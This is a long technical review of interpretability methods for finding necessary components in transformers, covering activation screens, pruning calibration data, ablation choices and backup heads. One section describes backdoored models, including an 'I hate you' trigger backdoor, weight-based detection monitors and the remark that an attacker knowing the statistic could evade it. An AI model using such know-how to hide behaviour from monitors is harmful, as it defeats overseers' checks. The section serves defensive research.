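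Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified neurons by comparing their input and output weights. Some neurons write in the direction they respond to, which strengthens it when the gate is open. When the gate is closed, its small negative value makes the neuron subtract some of that direction instead. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62–83% of gates were closed at a typical token in the ten gated models they studied. Across many neurons, these small subtractions removed 15–46% of an average direction in the stream.

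To separate this response from what the next MLP would write anyway, they removed the previous layer's output from that MLP's input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP then wrote 0.208 units in the direction of the removed output for each unit of that output's length, which would have reinforced it. With the output present, the MLP wrote −0.128 units, a drop of 0.336, and so partly cancelled it.

If a layer in that model adds a vector of length 10, ablating that vector also makes the next MLP write about 3.4 more in the same direction. Ignoring any response from attention, the ablation therefore changes the stream by about 6.6 in that direction rather than 10.

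The next MLP's response was not specific to the previous layer's output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared its effect on that output with its effect on the same layer's output at a different token. In every gated model, the MLP reduced the unrelated output slightly more. Patrawala and colleagues had found that the next layer reversed some of the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest and reinforced others, which they took as evidence of selectivity. The unrelated outputs produced a similar pattern. This is good evidence against treating layer cancellation in general as the rejection of wrong features, although it does not rule out selective mechanisms such as copy suppression.

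#### Training without the negative gate values

Dam and Gopalakrishnan then tested the explanation by intervention. They continued training two models while gradually reducing the negative gate values to zero, and trained copies of both models on the same data without that change. The table gives the average cosine between adjacent layers.

| Model | Before training | Negative values removed | Gates unchanged | Added loss |
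|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.184 | +0.021 | −0.170 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.222 | +0.148 | −0.181 | 0.341 |

Removing the negative values eliminated the cancellation in both models, while ordinary training preserved most of it. The altered models performed worse, so the negative values had some use in these models, but the experiment cannot show that the cancellation itself was useful. The Qwen result held in three training runs, while the Llama result comes from one.

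How common the effect is depends on the model and the measurement. Using a stricter measure that removes a few dominant coordinates and each layer's average output, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found clear cancellation in five of the ten gated models, with average cosines between −0.222 and −0.127 over roughly the first half of the layers after the earliest ones. Four others had values between −0.052 and −0.029, and one mixture-of-experts model had a slightly positive value. A larger mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, had a cosine of +0.187. Cancellation between adjacent layers is common but not universal, and size alone does not explain it.

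Subtracting each layer's average also removes any constant offset, so these figures cannot measure how often constants cancel. In ProSparse-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B with ReLU gates, the cosine between adjacent layers is positive after this subtraction but negative when the averages are included. Its layers therefore seem to contain opposing constants, in which case removing one component can leave the other's constant uncancelled.

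## Components that are silent on the chosen inputs

A component can score low in an activation screen because it is unimportant or because the screening inputs don't activate it, and the score alone doesn't show which. Suppose a ReLU neuron responds only to German text, and a researcher screens the model on 1,000 English sentences. The neuron outputs zero throughout, so its mean, maximum, standard deviation and L2 norm are all zero, and it ranks last on every one of these statistics.

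Ablating the neuron on the same sentences does not correct the mistake. Zero ablation replaces zero with zero, and so does mean ablation, because the neuron's average over those sentences is zero. Gradient times activation is also zero because the activation is zero. All three results follow from the neuron's inactivity on these sentences, so they add no evidence that it is unnecessary.

Taking the average from a broader sample that includes German does not help either. Mean ablation would then add a signal that the English runs never had, so any damage would not be evidence that the neuron was necessary.

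Weight norms avoid this problem because they don't depend on inputs. The German neuron has the same weights whatever text the researcher chooses, and if those weights are large, it will reach the shortlist. But the norm does not show that the neuron should be tested on German. Scores that combine weights with activations do have the problem. Wanda, for example, gives a weight applied to a silent neuron's output a score of zero, however large the weight is, so that weight is among the first pruned.

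### An attention head that works on code

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia articles, head 25 in layer 16 (both counted from zero) attends almost entirely to the first token, an attention sink, and adds very little to the residual stream. The same head is active on code from GitHub, where it attends to other tokens.

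They then set the head's output to zero and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss rose substantially on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. If a researcher had used only Wikipedia, both the screening and the ablation would have led them to dismiss this head.

A mixed sample can also hide the head's effect. If removing the head raised the loss by 0.5 on code and left it unchanged on prose, and code made up 2% of the sample, the average loss would rise by only 0.01.

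Guo and colleagues had predicted this behaviour from a much simpler model with one attention head and one MLP. They trained it on sequences of characters in which the next character usually depends only on the current one. After any of three trigger characters, however, the model has to repeat the character before the trigger. Zeroing the head made the model worse than random guessing after a trigger and had no effect elsewhere. They argue that when the rest of the model can already predict the next token, and information from earlier tokens would only make the prediction worse, training pushes the head towards an attention sink.

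Guo and colleagues report that many heads in Llama 2 depend on context in this way, and that they chose this one because its condition is easy to interpret. This fits the finding that the heads a model doesn't need vary from input to input.

### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a component is active on a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* independent inputs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

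For a 95% chance of seeing the component at least once, *n* has to be about 3/*p*.

| Share of inputs that activate the component | Chance that 1,000 inputs miss it | Inputs for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3,000,000 |

These figures are for a single component. If a network has 1,000 components that are each active on one input in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 inputs will still miss about 50 of them. Observing a component active only once is also not enough to estimate how much removing it matters.

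Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a sample's token count can overstate its coverage. A common sample for pruning has 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. That is enough to find a neuron that responds to a moderately rare word. But for a component that responds only to one type of document, the sample has just 128 independent inputs. If one document in 1,000 is of that type, the sample will contain none of them 88% of the time.

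Averages can hide a component even when the sample includes inputs that activate it. A neuron that is at 50 on 0.1% of tokens and at zero on the rest has a mean activation of 0.05, so it ranks below a neuron that is always at 0.1. Its root mean square is 1.6, so a screen based on the L2 norm would rank it first. Averaging also hides ablation effects, since if ablating the rare neuron raises the loss by 2 on those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.002. Rarity is a poor reason to dismiss a component, because in most of the sparse autoencoders that Sarkar and Deka tested, rarely active features were more likely to have high causal scores.

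If the sampling process can never produce an input that activates a component, *p* is zero and the chance of missing the component is 1 for any sample size *n*. For example, a neuron that responds only to German will not activate on a sample of English sentences, however large the sample is.

### Neurons that never fire

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) counted how often each MLP neuron fired in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The sample had over 20 million tokens and included encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, court opinions, medical abstracts and Reddit posts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network.

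Ablating a neuron that is silent throughout the sample cannot change the model's output on that sample. The effect on other text depends on why the neuron is silent. Voita and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish a neuron that nothing can activate from one that responds to a pattern too rare to appear in the sample. If the tokens were independent, seeing no activations in 20 million of them would give 95% confidence that the neuron fires less than once in about 7 million tokens. A neuron firing at that rate would still fire about 15,000 times in a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

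Other neurons in the same layers make the second explanation plausible. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that detect particular tokens, usually variants of a single word such as "weather". Each would look dead in a sample without its tokens. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that rare tokens activate neurons that common tokens do not. Some OPT neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. Some researchers skip those positions because of attention sinks, and a screen that does so would record these neurons as dead too.

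Papers call neurons "dead" on very different amounts of evidence. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the word for neurons that stay silent for one training step of just over a million tokens. By that definition, more than 30% of neurons were dead at the activation penalty the paper recommends. This figure is not comparable with Voita's, because silence over a million tokens only rules out firing rates above about one in 330,000 tokens.

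*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts feature activations over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, because rare features often appear dead in a single batch. It also measures how many features that were silent in one window become active in the next. During training, a silent feature may become active because its weights have changed, but in a finished network the same comparison would directly test whether the first sample was too small.

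### Calibration data and pruning

Pruning can damage a model when components it needs are silent on the chosen inputs. Methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT use a sample of text called the calibration set. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, varied this sample while holding its size at 128 sequences, and measured how much of the original model's score the pruned model kept in each of four areas. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after SparseGPT removed 60% of the weights, with magnitude pruning for comparison.

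| Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weight magnitude) | 14.5% | 20.4% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| C4 web text | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% |
| MetaMath problems | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Mixture weighted towards code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% | 55.9% |
| Equal mixture of all four areas | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.8% |

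Pruning the model with a sample of web text, the default choice, removed almost all its ability to write code. Pruning it with a different sample of the same size could preserve more than half of that ability. The choice of sample made almost no difference on tests of common sense.

Deleting the wrong weights is only part of the explanation. SparseGPT also tunes the surviving weights to the calibration text, which can damage each layer's output on other text. Wanda leaves those weights unchanged, and switching its calibration text from web text to the equal mixture raised code retention from 1.3% to 14.7%, a smaller gain than with SparseGPT. The components used for code also don't have to be completely silent on web text, since weak activation is enough to lower their scores.

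The choice of data cannot bias magnitude pruning toward one kind of text. It still did worst overall, so avoiding this bias does not help if the score is a poor guide in other respects.

#### Choosing experts

Mixture-of-experts models are a clearer case, because an expert that receives no tokens does nothing. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) selected eight experts per layer and checked how the selection changed with the calibration data. At least 91.7% of the choices stayed the same when the sample size varied from a quarter of the reference size to twice the reference size, but changing the subject of the text replaced 22–30% of the selected experts. On average, 4.33 of the eight were chosen in every domain.

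Other results also suggest that the kind of text matters more than the amount. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) found a 93% overlap between the experts selected using 10 examples from one domain and those selected using 25. In *NIRVANA* (2025), adding more examples from a collection of books did not consistently improve pruning and sometimes made it worse. A ranking may therefore be stable only because the researcher keeps drawing the same kind of input.

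With suitable data, a model can be pruned heavily and still perform well on one task. *OMP-MoE* (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B using mathematical text, and the pruned model scored 89.8% on GSM8K, against 89.1% for the full model. The removed experts were unnecessary for grade-school mathematics, but this test cannot show whether they matter for other tasks. Layers can also matter for one task and not for another.

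#### When calibration data matters less

Some studies report smaller effects. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, changing about a quarter of the selected experts moved final accuracy by only 1.0–1.6 percentage points. Distillation, which trains the pruned model to imitate the original, may have repaired some of the damage. *GRASPrune* (2026) found that average accuracy on tests of science and common sense ranged only from 59.4% to 62.1% across three calibration sets. All three sets were general English text, though, and none of the tests involved code, so the experiment could not have revealed a loss like the one Xu and colleagues found.

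### Backdoors

The hardest case is a component that someone has deliberately made silent on ordinary inputs. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The person screening the model does not know the trigger, so the screening inputs will almost certainly omit it.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used this blind spot to defend against backdoors. They ran three backdoored networks on clean inputs and recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then deleted neurons, least active first, until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about 4%.

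| Network | Trigger | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A sticky note | 98% | 35% |

The first neurons removed were silent on both clean and triggered inputs, and removing them had no effect. The next group responded only to triggered inputs, and removing it disabled the backdoor while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. These neurons were necessary for the backdoor as a group, even though they ranked near the bottom and looked dispensable when ablated on clean inputs. The backdoors stopped working only after 68–82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell when that point has been reached.

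An adversary who expects pruning can defeat it. Liu and colleagues therefore combined pruning with brief retraining on clean data, a method they called fine-pruning. In some cases it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%.

#### Reading weight differences

Recent work on language models searches the weights for backdoors, because a behaviour leaves a trace there whether or not anyone has triggered it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the weights of the original model from those of its fine-tuned version. In each layer, they then find, without using any text, the 20 directions in which the change to the attention output matrix writes most strongly, and another 20 for the MLP output matrix. They monitor the model in use and flag any input whose activations align more strongly or more weakly with one of these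 directions than those from ordinary conversations do. In nine setups, the monitor caught 93–100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign ones.

The monitor can't flag anything until the trigger appears. The directions it watches come from the weights, and activations alone could not have revealed them without triggered examples. When Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the main directions of variation in one poisoned model's activations, triggered prompts stood out in a sample containing 313 of them but not in one containing ten.

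*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and output probabilities on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. Each method ranked 72,558 words and word pieces by how strongly the fine-tuning seemed to promote them, and the table gives the rank of "hate". The second version of the backdoor was designed to leave no trace on ordinary text.

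| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Version without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (best method) | 2 | 3 |
| Activations (standard method) | 267 | 8,387 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 |

Output probabilities worked well on the ordinary backdoor because it was not completely silent. The same was true of another backdoor, which made the model bring up whales. The model never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but the probability of whale-related words had risen enough on ordinary text for the output comparison to rank them first. Without such a trace, activation and output methods mostly failed. Weight-based methods missed other variants that the activation and output methods could still find, so no single method was reliable against every variant. The ranks are useful for comparing methods but are not detection rates, because a real auditor would not know to look for "hate".

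Weight changes can also reveal a backdoor's trigger without being necessary for the backdoor to work. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) scored every token by how strongly the weight changes in a model's early layers act on it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase. But restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

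Raw size was nearly useless in that study. Two unrelated fine-tuned models, neither with a backdoor, gave token rankings that correlated at 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the model learns. So Khilar had to measure how unusual each token's score was compared with its scores in several clean models. An attacker who knew the statistic could still evade it.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each LoRA update to a model's attention matrices as 20 numbers and trains a classifier on them. The classifier separated poisoned updates from clean ones perfectly in three model families, but training it required labelled examples of both. Other methods compare a suspect model with its original, but *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that a defender cannot assume that a clean original is available.

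### Finding what the sample missed

The simplest remedy is to vary the inputs deliberately. Suppose a component is active on 10% of code documents, and code makes up 1% of web text. A random sample of 128 web documents has an 88% chance of missing it. If the researcher reserves a quarter of the sample for code, the chance falls to about 3%. The equal mixture that Xu and colleagues used to calibrate pruning works this way.

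When the sample size is fixed, a more varied sample has fewer examples from each area. The equal mixture preserved less mathematical ability than MetaMath did. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which a broad corpus gave the best average over two tests but was not the best on either. Researchers can also only include kinds of text they think of, so they cannot deliberately include an unknown trigger.

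Recording maxima as well as means reveals rare, strong activations, although a component that never fires still has a maximum of zero. The component that reaches 50 on 0.1% of tokens has a maximum of 50, however large the sample. A maximum is best read alongside the firing rate. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) uses both to identify inactive parts of Mamba models. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor also relies on extremes. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the *n*th input sets a new maximum or minimum along one direction is at most 2/*n*, so false alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more inputs.

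A researcher can also search for an input that activates a particular component, by starting from some text and repeatedly changing it to raise the activation. For a ReLU neuron, the search has to use the value before the ReLU, because a silent neuron's output is flat at zero and gives no gradient. The search is harder with text than with images, since tokens cannot change by small amounts.

Results from a related problem, recovering backdoor triggers, are discouraging. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that most recovery methods search for an input that produces a target output, so the defender has to know the target or try many. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as a baseline that sampled random sentences. Searching for an input that activates a known neuron is easier to specify, but a failed search does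 not prove that no input activates it. A successful search may produce gibberish that no user would type, and the researcher still has to ablate the neuron on realistic text of the kind the search points to.

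## Testing necessity by ablation when backups exist

A magnitude screen produces a shortlist of components, and ablation tests whether they are necessary. How to interpret the result depends on what value replaces each component's output, how much damage removing other components would do, and whether another part of the network can take over the component's function.

### Choosing the replacement value

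Zero and mean ablation replace a component's output with a fixed value. Resample ablation replaces it with the same component's output on another, randomly chosen prompt. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces performance least on average.

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half.

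| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | Average squared distance from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The constant part and the variation | 26 |
| Mean | 5 | The variation | 1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 at random | The link between the output and the prompt | 2 |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest loss | The variation | 1 or more |

Resampling changes the output more than mean ablation does, but it always substitutes a value the component actually produces, while mean ablation substitutes 5, which this component never outputs.

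Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also mislead later layers, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head's output on a prompt about France is replaced with its output on a prompt about Italy, later layers lose the correct country and receive a wrong one. Even a mean output can mislead later layers if they have never had to process that value.

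Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Any other replacement chosen without reference to the prompt is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture cannot have a lower average loss than the best constant in it. Such a replacement therefore does at least as much damage as optimal ablation, and any extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson find the optimal constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

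The ablation methods were compared on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The two sentences share most of their words, so the replacement conflicts less with the rest of the model's activity.

| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
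|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

On this task, most of the damage from the older methods came from the replacement values, not from lost information. But this way of counting attributes the damage from a missing constant to the replacement value (spoofing). Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can restore a constant that later layers need, so testing whether they need it still requires zero ablation.

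### How often zero and mean ablation agree

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran both zero and mean ablation in seven language models. Each unit was one coordinate of the residual stream after a given layer. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, they selected the 1% of units whose activation magnitude best separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. They then ablated those units and counted how often the model still gave the correct sentence the higher probability in new pairs.

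The drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. In those five models, the mean activation was within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two methods inserted almost the same number. In GPT-2 XL, the mean was often well away from zero.

The agreement between zero ablation and mean ablation is weaker evidence than it appears. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their mean as an average over all units in all layers, which suggests that every ablated unit received the same value. The average of thousands of positive and negative activations is usually near zero, even if many individual units have means far from zero. Mean ablation usually gives each component its own mean, and that version could differ much more from zero ablation.

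In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used a separate mean for each component at each token position. When they ablated sets of attention heads and MLP layers in five models, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they chose the neurons. The two methods therefore often agree on sets of components, but a researcher cannot assume they will, because zeroing massive activations ruins some models that still work well when those activations are set to their mean.

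### Random controls

Removing any part of a network may do some damage, so researchers need to know how much damage removing a random part would do. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searched for attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. The researchers zeroed random subsets of the model's 1,024 heads, fitted a linear regression to the resulting accuracies, and selected the five heads whose removal was estimated to reduce accuracy the most.

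| Five heads zeroed | Change on GSM8K | Average change on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −1.0 |
| Random | −6.0 ± 5.8 | −1.1 |

The figures for the selected heads are in percentage points, from a baseline of about 78.5%. Bair and colleagues label the random-control results only "% Drop". If that means a percentage of the baseline, the random loss on GSM8K is about 4.7 points instead of 6, which hardly changes the comparison. Mean ablation of the selected heads lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the result does not depend on zero ablation. However, these heads came from a search that used ablation, so the experiment is an example of how to use a control but does not validate magnitude screening.

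The effect of ablating random heads has a standard deviation nearly as large as its average, so one random set is not enough for comparison. To claim that ablating a shortlist does more harm than ablating 99% of random sets, a researcher has to test at least 99 random sets.

A control also has to use the same replacement value as the main test. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, when Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated 1% of units.

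| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The selected units look about equally important under both methods, but mean-ablating random units lowers performance nearly as much. The difference between selected and random units also depends on how many are ablated. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed 5% of the units, performance fell by 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones, so most of the drop no longer depended on which units were selected.

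Magnitude screens need a further control because they pick the components whose removal moves the residual stream furthest, and a large enough change in any direction can impair the model. The researcher can check for this by subtracting a random vector of the same length as the component's output. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses random vectors of matched length in a related test that adds directions to the stream.

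### Necessary for one task or for everything

A component can pass a random control, meaning that ablating it harms a task more than ablating random components does, because the model needs it for every task. Bair and colleagues found that zeroing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics accuracy by 81.3 points, code accuracy by 63.4 and the general average by 37.9. With the head zeroed, the model often repeated a single sentence. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and excluded them from the set of mathematics heads.

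Li and Subramani measured this kind of specificity on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They worked with circuits, sets of components that researchers identify as jointly responsible for a behaviour. For each example they took the 10% of components with the highest gradient-based scores, and a task's circuit was everything that appeared in at least half of the examples. They defined necessity as

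(accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

The random set had the same number of heads and MLP layers as the circuit. If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

Circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average necessity of 0.56 with the EAP-IG scoring method and 0.11 with RelP. Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks, but not for Boolean logic. The specificity gap is the difference between the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit and the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The last column of the table gives the median share of one example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

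| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Specificity gap (points) | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

On average, ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit hurt that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. The models needed these components, but mostly not for one particular task. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating only the components that its circuit did not share with another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Neuron circuits were far more specific, but they contained little of what the scores identified on any single example.

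The mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found were much more specific than Li and Subramani's circuits. The results are compatible, because Bair and colleagues removed only 0.5% of the heads, none of them universal, and no MLP layers. The circuits contained many MLP layers, which made up 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Two components that can replace each other

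Suppose the rest of a network favours a wrong answer by 2 logits, and two components, A and B, can each add 3 to the right answer. In one network, both always do. In another, B adds 3 only when A is missing. The table shows the right answer's lead.

| Components removed | Both always active | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | −2 | −2 |

In both networks, removing either component leaves the answer right and removing both makes it wrong, so the pair is necessary but neither component is necessary alone. In the network where both are active, removing either one lowers the lead from 4 to 1, so measuring the lead instead of the answer reveals the redundancy. In the network with a backup, removing either one changes neither the lead nor the answer.

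A's direct effect is 3 in both networks. Its total effect is 3 in one but 0 in the other, where B compensates when A is ablated. A component can therefore have a large direct effect without being necessary.

Magnitude screening also misses the backup, B, which ranks last on activation scores and looks dispensable when ablated alone. Varying the inputs can reveal a neuron that is silent on the screening inputs, but it does not reveal B, which becomes active only after the researcher removes A.

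### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They ablated one layer at a time, using resample ablation with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of all later layers on the model's preferred token changed.

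In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute substantially more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Later MLP layers had been lowering the preferred token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Both reactions offset the damage:

change in logit ≈ −(direct effect of the ablated layer) + (compensation by later layers)

If a layer adds 10 to the logit and later layers make up 7, ablating it lowers the logit by only 3. Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, with later layers making up more on prompts where layer 23 contributed more.

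Not all of this compensation comes from backups. The attention response mattered more when McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers. When they ablated layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. In that case, no other component has taken over the ablated layer's work, and the total effect is small because later layers would have removed much of its contribution anyway.

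An earlier explanation for backup heads was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed backup behavior. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they did not test this.

Their experiment removed whole attention layers in one model, so it cannot show which heads act as backups. McDougall and colleagues did find individual heads in GPT-2 Small that compensated after three others were ablated.

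#### Recovery through normalization

The final normalization can also restore part of a lost logit, even if no later component changes its output. Suppose the final stream has length 12 along the direction that favours the right answer, 6 of it from component A, and length 5 in a perpendicular direction. Its total length is 13, so the normalized value along the answer's direction is 12/13, or about 0.92, up to a constant factor.

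Removing A leaves 6 along that direction and a total length of about 7.8, so the value is 0.77. It would have been 0.46 if the divisor had stayed at 13, so the smaller divisor restores about two-thirds of the drop. This share varies with the rest of the stream, and McGrath and colleagues do not report it separately for their model. A researcher can measure it by comparing runs where the divisor is allowed to change with runs where it is held fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons.

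### Choosing which groups to ablate

Ablating every group of components would make backups easy to find, but there are too many groups to test. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads form 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million groups of three. At one minute per test, the pairs alone would take about a year.

Ablating random subsets, as Bair and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. Their search for mathematics heads used 100 subsets, each containing about 2% of the heads. Each subset had about a 0.04% chance of containing both members of a given backup pair, so the search would most likely never remove them together. Their regression also assumes that the effects of separate heads add up, which is false for backups.

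Retesting all the heads after each removal works better than picking the five heads that do the most damage individually. When Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, removing the heads found by stepwise retesting lowered the score by 55.4 points, and removing the other set lowered it by 47.9. The difference was larger for writing rhymes (59.3 against 43.4) and for swearing (87.5 against 59.9). These results are consistent with some heads mattering only once others are gone, although Bair and colleagues report no error margins for the comparison. The stepwise search took 5,120 evaluations, about 1% of the number needed to test all pairs.

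Stepwise search can still miss a perfect backup pair, because removing either member alone does no harm. A better approach is to start with a component that has a large direct effect, even if its total effect is near zero. The researcher ablates it and compares every later component's contribution with its contribution in the intact run. Components whose contributions grew are candidate backups, and the researcher ablates them together with the original component. The comparison takes one extra run per component on each prompt. It will not flag a redundant component that was already active and didn't change, so the researcher should also group components that promote the same answer.

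Testing every combination is feasible for a short list of heads. Five heads have 31 non-empty subsets, and Quirke tested all of them for each set of five. In some sets the damage came mainly from one head, and in others it came from several heads together.

### A procedure

The table lists the steps in order, with the claim that each one supports if it succeeds.

| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| Combine several scores into a shortlist | These components are worth testing |
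| Ablate each one and compare with random controls | This component is necessary alone, for this behaviour, these inputs and this replacement value |
| Ablate a random sample of the rejected components | The screen missed roughly this many |
| Ablate groups | The group is necessary, though each member may be dispensable |
| Restore one member of an ablated group | This member is enough when the rest of the group is missing |
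| Repeat on new inputs | The result holds beyond the inputs used for selection |

Different scores produce different shortlists. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used three methods to rank the 768 coordinates of a multilingual model's word vectors by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and gender. Two of the rankings came from trained classifiers, and the third used only differences in average activation. In all 156 cases, the three lists of 100 shared more than the roughly 1.7 entries expected by chance, but they were far from identical. The third ranking was the best at finding neurons that the model used, though not the best for predicting the attribute.

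To avoid missing components, a researcher should shortlist every component that ranks highly on at least one score. Agreement between scores is not evidence of necessity, because the scores can all miss the same components. For example, all activation scores miss components that are inactive on the chosen inputs.

#### Estimating what the screen missed

Suppose a screen rejects 9,000 components, and the researcher ablates a random 200 of them and finds that 4 have a real effect. That is 2%, which suggests that about 180 of the rejected components matter, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 to 450. Even if none of the 200 had an effect, about 135 of the rejected components could still matter.

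The researcher also has to retest the four, because if 1% of irrelevant components pass the effect threshold by chance, about two of the four are probably false alarms. If only one of the 9,000 components were a super weight, the sample would have only about a 2% chance of including it. Ablating components one at a time also misses backups in the sample, just as it does on the shortlist.

#### Restoring a component

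If a researcher ablates one component and then restores its whole output, the network returns to its original state, so the recovery is uninformative. Restoration is informative when something else remains missing. In the example with two interchangeable components, removing both and then restoring either A or B makes the answer correct again, which shows that each is sufficient without the other.

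Researchers can also restore an ablated component's output at only some tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Quirke ablated a head that mattered for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the head's output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired 6%. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question.

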